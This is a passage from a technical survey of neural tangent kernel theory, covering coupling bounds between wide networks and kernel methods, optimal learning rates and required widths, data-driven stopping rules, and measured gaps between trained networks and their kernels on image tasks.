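The problem starts in the output layer. One step changes its weights by an amount proportional to η times the activations of the last hidden layer. The output sums the products of these changes with the same m activations, so it changes by order ηm. With m = 10,000 and η = 1/√m = 0.01, this is of order 100. Under squared loss, the next gradient is proportional to the error, so it is also about 100 times larger, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to each output is a probability minus a label, so it stays between −1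 and 1 however large the output gets.

For a step size proportional to m^(−α) and a fixed number of steps, Haas and colleagues derive these regimes for deep networks:

| Step size | Cross-entropy loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 1 | stable | stable |
| 1/2 ≤ α < 1 | outputs grow as m^(1−α), gradients and activations stay bounded | unstable |
| α < 1/2 | unstable | unstable |

In the first row, the hidden activations change less as the width grows, which is the kernel regime. At α = 1/2, cross-entropy training has a well-defined infinite-width limit in which the features of every hidden layer keep changing.

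Haas and colleagues also tested other explanations for the large steps that work in practice. The catapult cannot account for them, because steps larger than order 1/m make the sharpness and the loss grow from the first updates in the two-layer linear model of Lewkowycz and colleagues under the usual scaling. The theory's prediction for the output layer also holds at realistic widths. In a transformer, the alignment between weight changes and incoming activations, which drives the output's growth, hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

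## Using the bound to show that networks learn as well as kernel methods

The error of kernel least squares on new data, and how fast it shrinks as the sample grows, are well understood. A coupling bound lets us apply this knowledge to networks whose predictions stay close to those of the kernel method.

### From a small gap to a small risk

Let f_ρ(x) be the mean label at input x, which is the best possible prediction under squared loss. The excess risk of a predictor f is then ½‖f − f_ρ‖², with ‖·‖ as before. If f_T is the trained network and g_T is kernel gradient descent with the limiting kernel, the triangle inequality gives

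‖f_T − f_ρ‖ ≤ ‖g_T − f_ρ‖ + ‖f_T − g_T‖.

If the kernel predictor is 0.1 away from f_ρ and the network is 0.01 away from the kernel predictor, then by the triangle inequality the network is at most 0.11 away from f_ρ. In general, squaring the triangle inequality shows that the network's excess risk is at most twice the sum of the kernel method's excess risk and the squared coupling gap. The factor of two comes from the squaring and does not change the convergence rate.

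The inequality also holds with the network and the kernel predictor exchanged. If the kernel predictor is 0.5 away from f_ρ, a network within 0.01 of the kernel predictor is at least 0.49 away from f_ρ. A coupling theorem that guarantees a small gap between the two predictors therefore implies that their errors are close, whether the kernel method does well or badly. The network can do much better than the kernel method only if the gap is large.

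### The best rate for the kernel

Two numbers determine how fast the kernel method learns. One is the smoothness β, which appeared earlier as Nguyen and Mücke's r. It limits how large the target's coefficients can be along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. At β = 1/2 the target lies in the kernel's function space.

The capacity γ describes the kernel and the distribution of the inputs. If sᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel's operator on that distribution, γ is a number between 0 and 1 for which

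Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) ≤ c·λ^(−γ) for every λ > 0,

with some constant c. The sum is the effective dimension. Each term is close to 1 if sᵢ is well above λ and close to 0 if it is well below, so the sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above λ. The condition always holds with γ = 1 for a bounded kernel. It holds with a smaller γ if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1/γ). For the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases and inputs spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions, γ is (d − 1)/d, or 0.9 in ten dimensions. Nguyen and Mücke noted in 2023 that little was known about the eigenvalues for other activations, so for tanh γ = 1 is the safe choice.

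The two numbers affect the risk through its two main parts. The first is the bias, the portion of the target that training has not yet fitted. After an effective training time of ηT, gradient descent has left unfitted a fraction of about e^(−sηT) of the target's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue s. The target's coefficient there is at most of order s^β. The product of this fraction and s^β is largest at s = β/(ηT), so the squared bias is at most of order (ηT)^(−2β).

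The other part is the variance, which comes from fitting noise in the labels. Each fitted direction adds variance of order 1/n. By time ηT, training has fitted the directions with eigenvalues above about 1/(ηT), and there are about (ηT)^γ of them. The variance is therefore of order (ηT)^γ/n.

Bias falls with training time and variance rises. They are equal at

ηT = n^(1/(2β+γ)),

and the squared error is then of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)). This rate is minimax optimal: for any learning method, some target and data distribution satisfying the same two conditions make the error shrink no faster.

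Suppose n = 10,000, β = 1/2 and γ = 1, ignoring constants. Training should stop at ηT = 100, where bias and variance are both 0.01. Stopping at ηT = 10 raises the bias to 0.1, and continuing to ηT = 1,000 raises the variance to 0.1. If the target is smoother, with β = 1, training can stop earlier, at ηT of about 22, with a squared error of about 0.002.

The full bound for the kernel method in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also contains a term of order (ηT)^(1−2β)/n. This term is smaller than the variance when 2β + γ > 1, which is one reason the theorems assume this condition. The condition also keeps the stopping time below n, as the coupling theorems require.

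### How wide the network has to be

The network achieves the same optimal rate as the kernel method if its squared coupling gap is no larger than the kernel method's squared error. That error is t^(−2β), where t = n^(1/(2β+γ)) is the optimal stopping time. For deep networks of width m with bounded smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues bound the squared gap by C^L·d·t⁴/m, up to logarithms. Setting this bound equal to t^(−2β) gives a width of order C^L·d·t^(2β+4).

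Their version for stochastic gradient descent has a larger gap, t⁵/m, and a noise term of order η. The step size must therefore shrink to about t^(−2β), and the number of steps grows to t^(2β+1). In the example, the algorithm takes 10,000 steps of size 0.01, each using one random example, while full-batch training takes 100 steps, each using all 10,000 examples. Stochastic gradient descent thus computes 100 times fewer gradients. However, its guarantee requires 100 times the width, and the computation for one gradient in a deep network grows as the square of the width.

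For deep ReLU networks, the other paper by Zhou and colleagues proves the same rate with a gap of order L^(14/3)·t⁴/m^(1/3). Because of the cube root, the required width grows as t^(6β+12), the cube of the width required in the smooth case. But it grows only polynomially with depth, with a factor of L¹⁴ in place of C^L.

Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, study two-layer ReLU networks and train only the hidden weights. Their theorem covers targets in the kernel's function space and inputs from any distribution with a density and a bounded range. Comparable earlier results assumed, for example, that the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The theorem also allows a constant step size and needs no bound on λ0.

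All the results below reach the rate n^(−2β/(2β+γ)), up to logarithmic factors. The widths leave out constants, logarithms, depth and input dimension. The last two columns are for n = 10,000, β = 1/2 and γ = 1.

| Result | Network and training | Steps | Width | Steps, example | Width, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki (2021) | two-layer smooth, one pass of averaged stochastic gradient descent, β from 1/2 to 1 | n | exp(n) | 10⁴ | 10⁴³⁴³ |
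| Nguyen and Mücke | two-layer smooth, gradient descent | t | t^(2β) for β ≥ 1/2, t^(3−4β) below | 100 | 100 |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep smooth, gradient descent | t | t^(2β+4) | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep smooth, stochastic gradient descent | t^(2β+1) | t^(2β+5) | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep ReLU, gradient descent | t | t^(6β+12) | 100 | 10³⁰ |
| Yang and Li | two-layer ReLU, gradient descent, β = 1/2 | t | t^12.5 | 100 | 10²⁵ |

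The width given for Nitanda and Suzuki comes from the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, who add that later work reduced it to a polynomial when γ = 1. Nguyen and Mücke point out that Nitanda and Suzuki's rate is optimal only up to β = 1, while their own keeps improving for smoother targets.

The example's sample size is smaller than the deep theorems cover. For β = 1/2, γ = 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the smooth theorem requires n to be at least about 4 × 10⁸, which keeps the stopping time safely below its limit of order n/log n. At that sample size, t is about 20,000 and the width about 3 × 10²¹. The table is therefore better for comparing growth rates. Four times as much data doubles t, which doubles the shallow width and multiplies the deep smooth width by 32.

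Greater depth doesn't improve the rate in these results. Nguyen and Mücke cite work showing that the kernels of deep ReLU networks have essentially the same eigenvalue decay as those of shallow ones, so γ is the same. Yang and Li observe that their two-layer network matches the rate others proved for deeper networks, with a much smaller width.

### Why 100 neurons in one proof and 10¹⁰ in the other

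Both proofs cover smooth activations and full-batch gradient descent, but they compare the network with different kernels. The proof by Zhou and colleagues requires the predictors for K^m and K to agree. Their stability bound multiplies the largest difference between the two kernels by t², which is 10,000 in the example. The bound therefore guarantees that the predictors are within 0.1 of each other only if the kernels differ by at most about 10⁻⁵ at every pair of inputs. A sampling error of 1/√m is that small only when m is at least 10¹⁰.

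For learning, Nguyen and Mücke only need K^m to have about the same effective dimension as K and to represent the target about as well. The entries of K^m are off by about 10 percent at width 100, but this does not matter if those two conditions hold. Results on random features show that about t^(2β) independent neurons are enough for both.

Deep networks lack this independence. Zhou and colleagues explain that the effective dimension of K^m can still be controlled when γ = 1, because the kernel is bounded, but they know of no such argument for smaller γ. Even with γ = 1, a proof that uses K^m would have to show that the random kernel can represent the target.

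The other difference is the movement radius, which is logarithmic in the shallow proof when β is at least 1/2 and √(ηT) in the deep one. Nguyen and Mücke bound the network's distance from the target by

C·R³/√m + ε_T + C′·T^(−β),

where R is the movement radius and ε_T is an error that a large enough width makes as small as one likes. If R is logarithmic, the first part drops below T^(−β) at a width of order T^(2β), up to logarithms.

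But the constant in the logarithmic radius is large. At T = 100 the radius is 737, and its cube is 4 × 10⁸. With C = 1, reducing the first part to 0.1 takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ neurons. With the simpler radius √(ηT) = 10, it would take 10⁸. The width of 100 therefore shows only how the required width grows with the sample size, and the theorem does not guarantee that a network of 100 neurons learns well.

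The shallow result nevertheless suggests that the general coupling bound is loose for learnable targets. If the predictors for K^m and K are both within order t^(−β) of the target, they are within order t^(−β) of each other. This happens at a width of order t^(2β), far below the width at which the uniform comparison becomes informative. The uniform comparison must also hold for pure-noise labels, and it does not use the assumption that the target is smooth.

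### Choosing the stopping time and the width from data

The optimal stopping time depends on β and γ, which nobody knows in advance. Yang and Li remove part of the problem with a rule that needs only the eigenvalues sᵢ of the limiting matrix G/n and the noise variance ν. Training continues for as long as

(ν/n) Σᵢ min(ηT·sᵢ, 1) ≤ 1/(ηT).

The left side estimates the variance, since the sum counts the directions fitted so far, and the right side has the same order as the squared bias when β = 1/2. The rule does not use the labels, so one can compute the stopping time before training, and the rule cannot stop earlier when the target is smoother.

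A stopping rule that adapts to the target has to use the residuals, the differences between labels and predictions. The classical discrepancy principle stops training when the mean squared residual falls to the noise variance ν. This is imprecise because the average squared noise in a sample fluctuates by about ν/√n. With n = 10,000 and ν = 1, the fluctuation is about 0.01, five times the squared error of about 0.002 for a target with β = 1 and γ = 1.

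Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, build on an earlier remedy, which gives less weight to directions that training has hardly started to fit. Let sⱼ and vⱼ now be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the initial matrix G^m/n. For a time scale S, direction j gets the weight wⱼ = 1 − (1 − ηsⱼ)^S, the fraction that S steps of gradient descent would fit. If r is the vector of residuals after T steps, the rule checks whether

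Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼ·r)² ≤ cν Σⱼ wⱼ,

where c is a constant, and log log n replaces the sum on the right if that sum is smaller. With c = 1, the right side is what pure noise would produce on average.

Celisse and Wahl, who proposed these weights, used a single time scale S, and a poor choice of S stops training too early. Nguyen and Mücke require the inequality to hold at every scale T, eT, e²T and so on up to n, and they stop training at the first step T for which it does.

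The width comes from an outer loop over m = 2, 7, 20 and so on, the powers of e rounded down, ending near n. At each width, the algorithm computes the stopping time from the initial kernel, without training the network. It accepts the width if the stopping time is below m and

c′·log⁸(n)/m ≤ (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ,

where the weights now use the stopping time as their scale and c′ is another constant. The inequality makes the error from the random draw of neurons smaller than the estimated variance.

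Under the theorem's assumptions, a two-layer network with this width and stopping time reaches the optimal rate for any β of at least 1/2, without knowledge of β or γ. The assumptions are:

- The noise variance is known and the same at every input. Celisse and Wahl showed that one can estimate it from the data without losing the guarantee.
- The noise has tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, up to a constant.
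- The effective dimension at λ = 1/T lies between two constant multiples of T^γ, so γ describes the eigenvalues from below as well as from above.
- The activation has bounded first and second derivatives, and the network starts at zero through symmetric initialisation.

Two features limit the rule's use for networks. First, the theorem's constants c and c′ may depend on β and γ, which the rule is supposed to do without, although Nguyen and Mücke conjecture that setting both constants to 1 works for their random-feature version. Second, the factor log⁸(n) is large, about 5 × 10⁷ for n = 10,000. With c′ = 1 and a sum of weights of 100, the acceptance condition would then require a width of about 5 billion, but the loop ends near a width of 10,000. For kernel methods with random features, log n replaces log⁸(n), and the condition is met at a width of about 1,100.

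The experiments test only this random-feature version, with a Gaussian kernel and no trained network. Nguyen and Mücke compared their rule with Celisse and Wahl's over 200 repetitions on synthetic data, with 1,000 training points in three dimensions and a linear target. Celisse and Wahl's rule tended to stop too early and varied more between repetitions. The new rule had the same advantage on a concrete-strength dataset with eight input variables. The new rule typically chose about d√n random features, or 95 for the synthetic data, and the test error hardly improved with more. These results support the stopping rule for kernel methods, but they do not show whether its recommended width suits networks.

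### The same argument in other problems

The transfer argument works wherever a larger problem contains a least-squares regression. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Neural Network-Based Score Estimation in Diffusion Models*, applied it to diffusion models, which generate images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to data. Training such a model amounts to predicting the clean sample from a noisy one. Han and colleagues use a two-layer ReLU network and split its error into four parts. Two of these are the coupling error, which is the gap between the network and kernel regression, and the early-stopping error, which is the error of kernel regression on a target inside the kernel's function space.

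The remaining two parts arise because the true target may lie outside that space. Han and colleagues replace it with a nearby function inside the space, which introduces an approximation error. They then compare kernel regression on the real labels with kernel regression on labels shifted to match the replacement, which adds a label-mismatch error. Because the noisy inputs are unbounded, the argument applies only inside a ball of radius R, and the error outside it is of order R^(d−2)·e^(−R²/4).

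*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (November 2026) applies early-stopped networks to bilevel problems, which occur in causal inference and reinforcement learning. In these problems, an outer optimisation depends on the solution of an inner regression. With squared losses, the gradient for the outer variable contains two unknown regression functions, and a separate two-layer ReLU network estimates each one. Only the inner function changes with the outer variable, so the algorithm trains the network for the other function only once.

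After many small outer steps, the average squared gradient is at most about 140G²(e_h + e_b). The terms e_h and e_b are the mean squared errors of the two regressions, and G bounds the derivative of the inner regression's labels with respect to the outer variable. More outer steps cannot lower this bound. The regression whose error falls more slowly with more data dominates it, so both datasets have to grow together. The constant 140 is large. If all labels lie in [−1, 1], G = 1 and both errors are 0.01, the bound is 2.8, while the squared gradient can never exceed 4.

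The paper must also handle unlucky initialisations, because it bounds an average over all random draws and the coupling argument covers only the likely ones. It therefore replaces the trained network with zero on a rare event, outside which the network provably stays in the kernel regime.

### Proofs that do not use a kernel predictor

Algorithmic stability gives another way to bound the error on new data. It measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced by a fresh one. The expected difference between test loss and training loss equals the average change in the loss at the replaced example, so a stable algorithm cannot overfit much.

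Suppose every prediction error of the two-layer tanh network stays below 1. Replacing one of the n training examples then changes each gradient step by at most 2η/n, where η is the step size. The loss of a wide network is nearly convex, and a small gradient step on a convex loss does not move two weight vectors further apart. After T steps, the weights trained with and without the replacement therefore differ by at most about 2ηT/n, and so do the predictions. For n = 10,000 and ηT = 100, this bound is 0.02.

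Richards and Kuzborskij show that the training loss after T steps is at most the loss at any nearby weights plus a penalty of order 1/(ηT). The sum of ηT/n and 1/(ηT) is smallest at ηT = √n, which gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. Zhou and colleagues attribute this rate to Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) and to later stability proofs for shallow networks with smooth activations.

These two terms match the kernel method's variance at γ = 1 and its squared bias at β = 1/2. The basic stability bound therefore gives the same rate as the kernel route when nothing more is known about the target or the eigenvalues. With β = 1, the kernel route lowers the error in the example from 0.01 to about 0.002, while the basic stability bound stays at 0.01.

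In exchange, a stability proof doesn't tie the network's predictions to those of a kernel method, so it sets no limit on how well the network can do. It compares the trained network with the best set of weights near the starting weights, evaluated with the real network. The difference is smaller in practice, because the proof needs the loss to be nearly convex and therefore needs a wide network. Richards and Kuzborskij's width condition of (ηT)⁵ comes to 10¹⁰ neurons at ηT = 100, the same as for the deep kernel comparison.

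Stability arguments also apply to classification, which the squared-loss coupling theorems do not cover. According to Zhou and colleagues, Taheri and colleagues (2025) proved stability-based guarantees for deep smooth networks in this setting.

Other proofs bound the complexity of the whole class of functions that training can reach. Zhou and colleagues describe such results by Kohler and by Kohler and Krzyżak, for targets with about p derivatives. The squared error is of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)), up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For n = 10,000, p = 2 and d = 10, this rate is about 0.07. The smoothness p is easier to interpret than β, which depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions. However, these estimators are linear combinations of many small networks, whose number grows with n, and the size the theorems require grows as n to a power proportional to L(2p + d)⁴. For p = 2 and d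 = 10, (2p + d)⁴ alone is 38,416.

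## Measured gaps between trained networks and their kernels

On small, easy problems, networks with a few hundred neurons per layer already behave much like their kernels, although the theorems guarantee this only at widths in the millions. On image classification the results are mixed, and for some architectures a clear gap remains at every width researchers have tried.

### A direct test of the coupling bound

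Zhou and colleagues tested their full-batch theorem in the same runs that showed how far the weights move. For inputs on the unit sphere in five dimensions, the noiseless labels were

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃ + 0.04x₄² − 0.04.

In one experiment, networks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons per hidden layer were trained five times each and compared with kernel gradient descent using the limiting kernel. The step size was 0.2/s₁, a tenth of the stability limit. After a short initial phase, the mean squared gap between the network and kernel predictors fell during training, even though the weights kept moving away from their starting values. Wider networks had smaller gaps, and their test errors were closer to the kernel method's.

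The gap shrinks with training time even though the theorem's bound grows as (ηT)⁴, likely because the target is easy to learn. Its linear term accounts for about 93 percent of its mean square, and there is no label noise. The network and the kernel predictor both learn such a function quickly, and they get closer to each other as they approach it.

With all constants and logarithms set to one, the bound on the squared gap is d(ηT)⁴/m. For d = 5, reducing it to 0.01 takes 5 million neurons per layer at ηT = 10 and 50 billion at ηT = 100. At the largest width in the experiment, 512, the bound at ηT = 10 is about 98, while the mean square of the labels is 0.054. As long as neither training loss rises, the squared gap on the training inputs cannot exceed four times that mean square, or 0.21, which follows without any theory of wide networks. At ηT = 10, the theorem's bound is tighter than 0.21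 only above about 230,000 neurons per layer.

For a two-layer network, a short calculation gives a much smaller number. Take fixed output signs, inputs of length one, |σ′| at most 1 and a symmetric start. Let r(τ) be the errors that gradient flow with the limiting kernel leaves on the training inputs at time τ. By the damped-deviations identity, the sampling gap on those inputs is, up to sign, exactly

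∫₀ᵗ e^(−G^m(t−τ)/n) (G^m − G) r(τ)/n dτ.

The exponential never lengthens a vector. G^m/n is an average of m/2 independent matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the expected squared length of (G^m − G)r/n is at most (2/m)·r·(G/n)r. The squared length of r falls at the rate 2r·(G/n)r, which means that the integral of r·(G/n)r over all time is at most |y|²/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the mean squared sampling gap, averaged over random starts, by

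(t/m) · (mean squared label).

For t = 10, m = 512 and the labels above, this is about 0.001, and it grows in proportion to t rather than t⁴. The calculation ignores the linearisation and drift gaps and covers only the training inputs, so it does not replace the theorem. It suggests that much of the slack comes from allowing the kernel error to be equally large in every direction. The random draw of neurons produces only a small error in directions with small eigenvalues.

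None of this settles whether the exponent 4 is necessary. Theorem 3 is an upper bound that has to hold for every target with labels in [−1, 1], including pure noise, so one easy target cannot refute it. Nor can we assume that a matching lower bound exists. The dependence on width is better supported. With a single training example, the predictions for K^m and K at a new input settle at values that differ by order 1/√m, so a squared gap of order 1/m is the best one can expect at a fixed training time. To test the time exponent, an experiment would have to vary ηT at fixed width and use labels that are hard for the kernel to fit, such as noise.

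### The gap between distributions

Mosig García and colleagues measured how far the distribution of trained networks' outputs is from the Gaussian that infinite-width theory predicts. At each of several widths from 2 to 256, they trained 10,000 two-layer sigmoid networks from independent random starts on one training point on the real line, with 100 steps of size 0.1. They then computed the quadratic Wasserstein distance between the networks' outputs at a test input and 10,000 samples from the predicted Gaussian. The distance fell as the width grew, and they fitted a power law to the decline.

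Almost all of this happened outside the range the theorem covers. Its width condition requires about 1,700 neurons for a training input of size one with label one.

The experiment supports convergence during training, but its fitted decay is weak evidence on whether (log m)/m is the right rate, because sampling noise may hide the true decay. A sample of N draws differs from the distribution it came from by a squared distance of up to order 1/√N, or 0.01 for N = 10,000. Mosig García and colleagues conclude that widths up to about 650 are safe from this noise, because their bound of (log m)/m stays above 0.01 until then. But that compares the noise with the bound, not with the distance itself. If the squared distance fell as 1/m², as it does at initialisation, it would reach 0.01 at a width of about 10, ignoring constants. For nearly Gaussian outputs, the sampling noise is probably closer to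 1/N, which would move the crossing to a width of about 100.

In a second experiment, they trained 100 networks on two points at widths 700 and 1,000, for effective training times of about 57 and 280 on the averaged loss. They plotted the learned functions from −10 to 10 against the mean and 95 percent band of the Gaussian process. They also conjecture that the result extends to activations outside their assumptions, partly because ReLU networks behaved the same way in their tests.

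### Trained networks against their linearisations

Many of these measurements follow a pattern that Lee, Xiao and colleagues set in 2019. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers and a range of widths m on 128 handwritten digits from MNIST for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as 1/√m, and the relative change in the matrices between them fell as 1/m. The relative change in the tangent kernel fell at a rate close to 1/m. They proved only a 1/√m bound for the kernel, but Huang and Yau derived the 1/m rate for smooth activations over limited times.

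The same rates explain why, in another of their experiments, a network's own initial kernel predicted its outputs more accurately throughout than the limiting kernel did. The network had five hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU neurons and was trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. At width 2,048, 1/m is about 0.0005 and 1/√m is about 0.022, so the random draw of neurons shifts the kernel roughly 45 times as much as training does, ignoring constants.

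The final root-mean-square gap between a network and its linearisation fell with width in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. It grew with the number of training examples, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. Larger training sets therefore require wider networks to keep the gap the same, as the theory predicts.

The largest test in "Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent" used a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and squared loss. The network's loss and accuracy curves agreed well with those of its linearisation. Agreement was harder to maintain under cross-entropy loss, where the outputs grow without limit late in training. If a narrow network had already drifted from its linearisation by then, the gap became large. With squared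 loss, the outputs of both models settle at the labels, so the models agree again on the training inputs.

### Convolutional networks as depth and width grow together

All these experiments increase the width at a fixed depth. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) varies both depth and width. The convolutional networks had tanh activations, 2 to 32 layers, 16 to 256 channels per layer, and global average pooling (averaging each channel over all image positions) before the output. The task was to tell airplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Training used full-batch gradient descent and stopped when the mean squared error reached 0.1 or after 100,000 steps, with three random starts per configuration.

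The variance of the initial weights determines how signals travel through a deep network. Different inputs become more alike with each layer in the ordered regime, while similar inputs drift apart in the chaotic regime. The critical variance is the boundary between the two. Matveev and colleagues tested one value in each regime.

The spread of K^m(x, x) before training was its variance over 1,000 random initialisations, divided by its squared mean. Hanin and Nica had shown that this kind of spread depends on the ratio of depth to width in fully connected ReLU networks. In the convolutional networks, it grew with L/C (layers divided by channels) at the critical and chaotic initialisation variances. At the critical variance, the curves for different channel counts nearly coincided when plotted against L/C. In the ordered regime, the spread stayed small at any depth.

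Change during training was measured by the rotation of the kernel matrix on 256 images, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the initial and final matrices. Rotation generally grew with L/C in all three regimes, including the ordered one. With 256 channels in the ordered regime, it rose by a factor of ten with depth while the spread at initialisation hardly changed. A kernel that is nearly deterministic at initialisation can therefore still change a lot during training, so checking it only at initialisation is not enough to show that a network is in the kernel regime. Slow training may explain some of the extra rotation, because deep networks in the ordered regime need more steps to reach the target error, and the deepest did not train at all.

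The comparison runs used fully connected networks whose hidden layers had nine times as many neurons as the convolutional networks had channels, so that neurons in both received the same number of inputs. At small L/C, the convolutional kernels rotated considerably more than the fully connected ones. Their norm also changed by an amount comparable to the norm itself, even where the rotation was small.

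A change in the kernel's norm harms the kernel description less than a rotation does. If training multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, gradient flow follows the same path at a different speed and ends at the same predictor, whereas rotation changes the final prediction. Matveev and colleagues did not compare the networks' predictions with those of a kernel method, so they measured a cause of the gap but not the gap itself. They call the study preliminary because it covers one family of networks and one classification task.

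### Accuracy on images

Comparing accuracy is a cruder test, but it can be done on realistic data. Arora and colleagues made this comparison possible for convolutional networks with pooling by computing the limiting kernel exactly on all of CIFAR-10. They trained finite networks with 1,024 channels per layer on squared loss, without data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. For each architecture, they reported the best of three step sizes. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and depth counts all layers.

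| Depth | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4 percent accuracy. With pooling, the networks led by 5 to 7 points from depth 4 onwards. Without pooling, the kernel led up to depth 6 but then fell behind, and it trailed by 11.5 points at depth 21.

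Two classifiers whose accuracies differ by 5.5 points must disagree on at least 5.5 percent of the test images, so these networks were not close to the limiting kernel predictor. Classifiers with equal accuracy can still disagree, because they can make their mistakes on different images.

Kernels built from random gradients at initialization fall furthest behind the exact limiting kernel when pooling is used. In classifying airplanes against cars with 128 channels and no pooling, they reached 85 to 89 percent accuracy, compared with 92 to 93 percent for the exact kernel. With pooling at depth 11, the exact kernel reached 95.4 percent and the random one 56.6 percent, barely better than guessing. The initial kernel can therefore predict a particular wide network's behavior better than the limiting kernel does and still be a much worse classifier.

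Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, using fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. In the base case they trained with small steps, squared loss and no regularisation, which keeps a network as close to its kernel as possible. The kernels outperformed the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks without pooling, but did worse than the convolutional networks with pooling.

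The fully connected networks did worse than the kernel mainly because of random initialisation. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different initialisations matched the kernel's performance. Subtracting the initial output, which has the same effect as a symmetric initialisation, sped up training and improved accuracy for the two architectures without pooling. The pooled networks outperformed their kernel, and neither change narrowed that gap, while averaging widened it.

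Standard training practices also create gaps between networks and their kernels. Using a step size above the limit for linearised training added about 1 to 2 points in most cases, and 5 points for one version of the convolutional network without pooling. Weight decay added 1 to 2 points in every case. Combining weight decay with early stopping added 10 to 15 points for convolutional networks without pooling, enough for them to outperform the kernels.

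Regularised whitening, a preprocessing step that reduces the correlations between pixels, raised the pooled tangent kernel's accuracy to 83.2 percent and cut its deficit to 1 to 2 points. Averaging 32 kernel predictors, each fitted to a differently augmented copy of the data, gave 83.7 percent. So part of the gap that Arora and colleagues measured came from how the images were presented to the kernel, rather than from what a finite network learns.

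The kernel of an infinitely wide network that trains only its last layer beat the tangent kernel in most comparisons, reaching 84.8 percent accuracy with pooling and augmentation. This counts against the idea that the tangent kernel captures the benefit of training all the layers.

After more than 10 million training steps, the linearised finite pooled network had fitted less than 90 percent of the training images. It classified about 70 percent of the test images correctly, fewer than either the real network or the infinite-width kernel. Pooling spreads the kernel's eigenvalues so widely that training slows by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels. The good agreement in the 2019 residual-network experiment therefore does not extend to every pooled network trained to the end.

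Greater width also usually improved accuracy, but convolutional networks without pooling in the 1/√m scaling did best at an intermediate width. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues suggest that these networks must be far from the kernel regime to benefit from the way convolutions treat shifted images. In a test with shifted images, a wide network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow network with weight decay lost it much more slowly.

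These results are six years old and cover architectures that are small by current standards, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. The general finding has held up in the literature. Guillen and colleagues (2026) still cite this study and Wenger and colleagues (2024) as evidence that finite networks can deviate considerably from infinite-width predictions. Guillen and colleagues tested their own corrections in powers of 1/m only at initialisation, not on trained predictors.

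### Choosing a width from the initial kernel

The kernel can still be informative about a network that does not follow it. In *Training-Free Determination of Network Width via Neural Tangent Kernel*, Sunada, Yamasaki and Maki (2026) estimate what they call the cardinal width, beyond which a larger network no longer improves test performance. They give theoretical and experimental evidence that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel strongly influences the test loss of wide, finite networks. Their estimate uses a quantity based on this eigenvalue, computed at initialisation without any training. They report that the method works across several datasets and architectures.

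The two-layer case makes the idea plausible. When only the hidden weights train, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix is zero until md reaches n, and it approaches λ0 as the width grows. Once it levels off, extra neurons no longer make the hardest direction easier to fit. For 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, the eigenvalue cannot be positive below 100 neurons, whereas the mildest of the convergence proofs requires a width of order n²/λ0², which is 4 million for λ0 = 0.5 and more for smaller λ0. A practical rule has to work between these two widths, where the theorems give no guarantee, so the evidence for it is mostly empirical. A network whose test performance has stopped improving with width may still not match its kernel, since it can level off at an accuracy well above or below that of kernel regression.

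## Scalings and tasks for which networks leave the kernel

Large steps can take a wide network out of the kernel regime, and so can the choice of factor that multiplies its output. If the factor is much larger than 1/√m, where m is the width, even a narrow network behaves like a linear model. If the factor is 1/m, the distance neurons move does not shrink as the width grows, and the network has a different infinite-width limit.

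### The scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that near-linear training depends more on scale than on width. If the output of any smooth model is multiplied by a constant α and is initially zero, the unscaled output only has to change by order 1/α to fit a label of order one, so the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The second-order Taylor term is then of order α·(1/α)² = 1/α, which vanishes as α grows.

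The output scale α affects how much the tangent kernel changes even in a model with a single weight. The model f = α(w² − 1), started at w = 1 and trained to fit the label 1, ends at w² = 1 + 1/α. Its tangent kernel is 4α²w², so it grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. The kernel doubles when α = 1 and grows by one percent when α = 100.

Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training, and they derive a criterion for it by comparing two effects of one small gradient step. The step lowers the loss by some fraction and changes the gradient of the output by some other fraction. Training is lazy if the first fraction is much larger than the second. For squared loss this holds when

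|f₀ − y| · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

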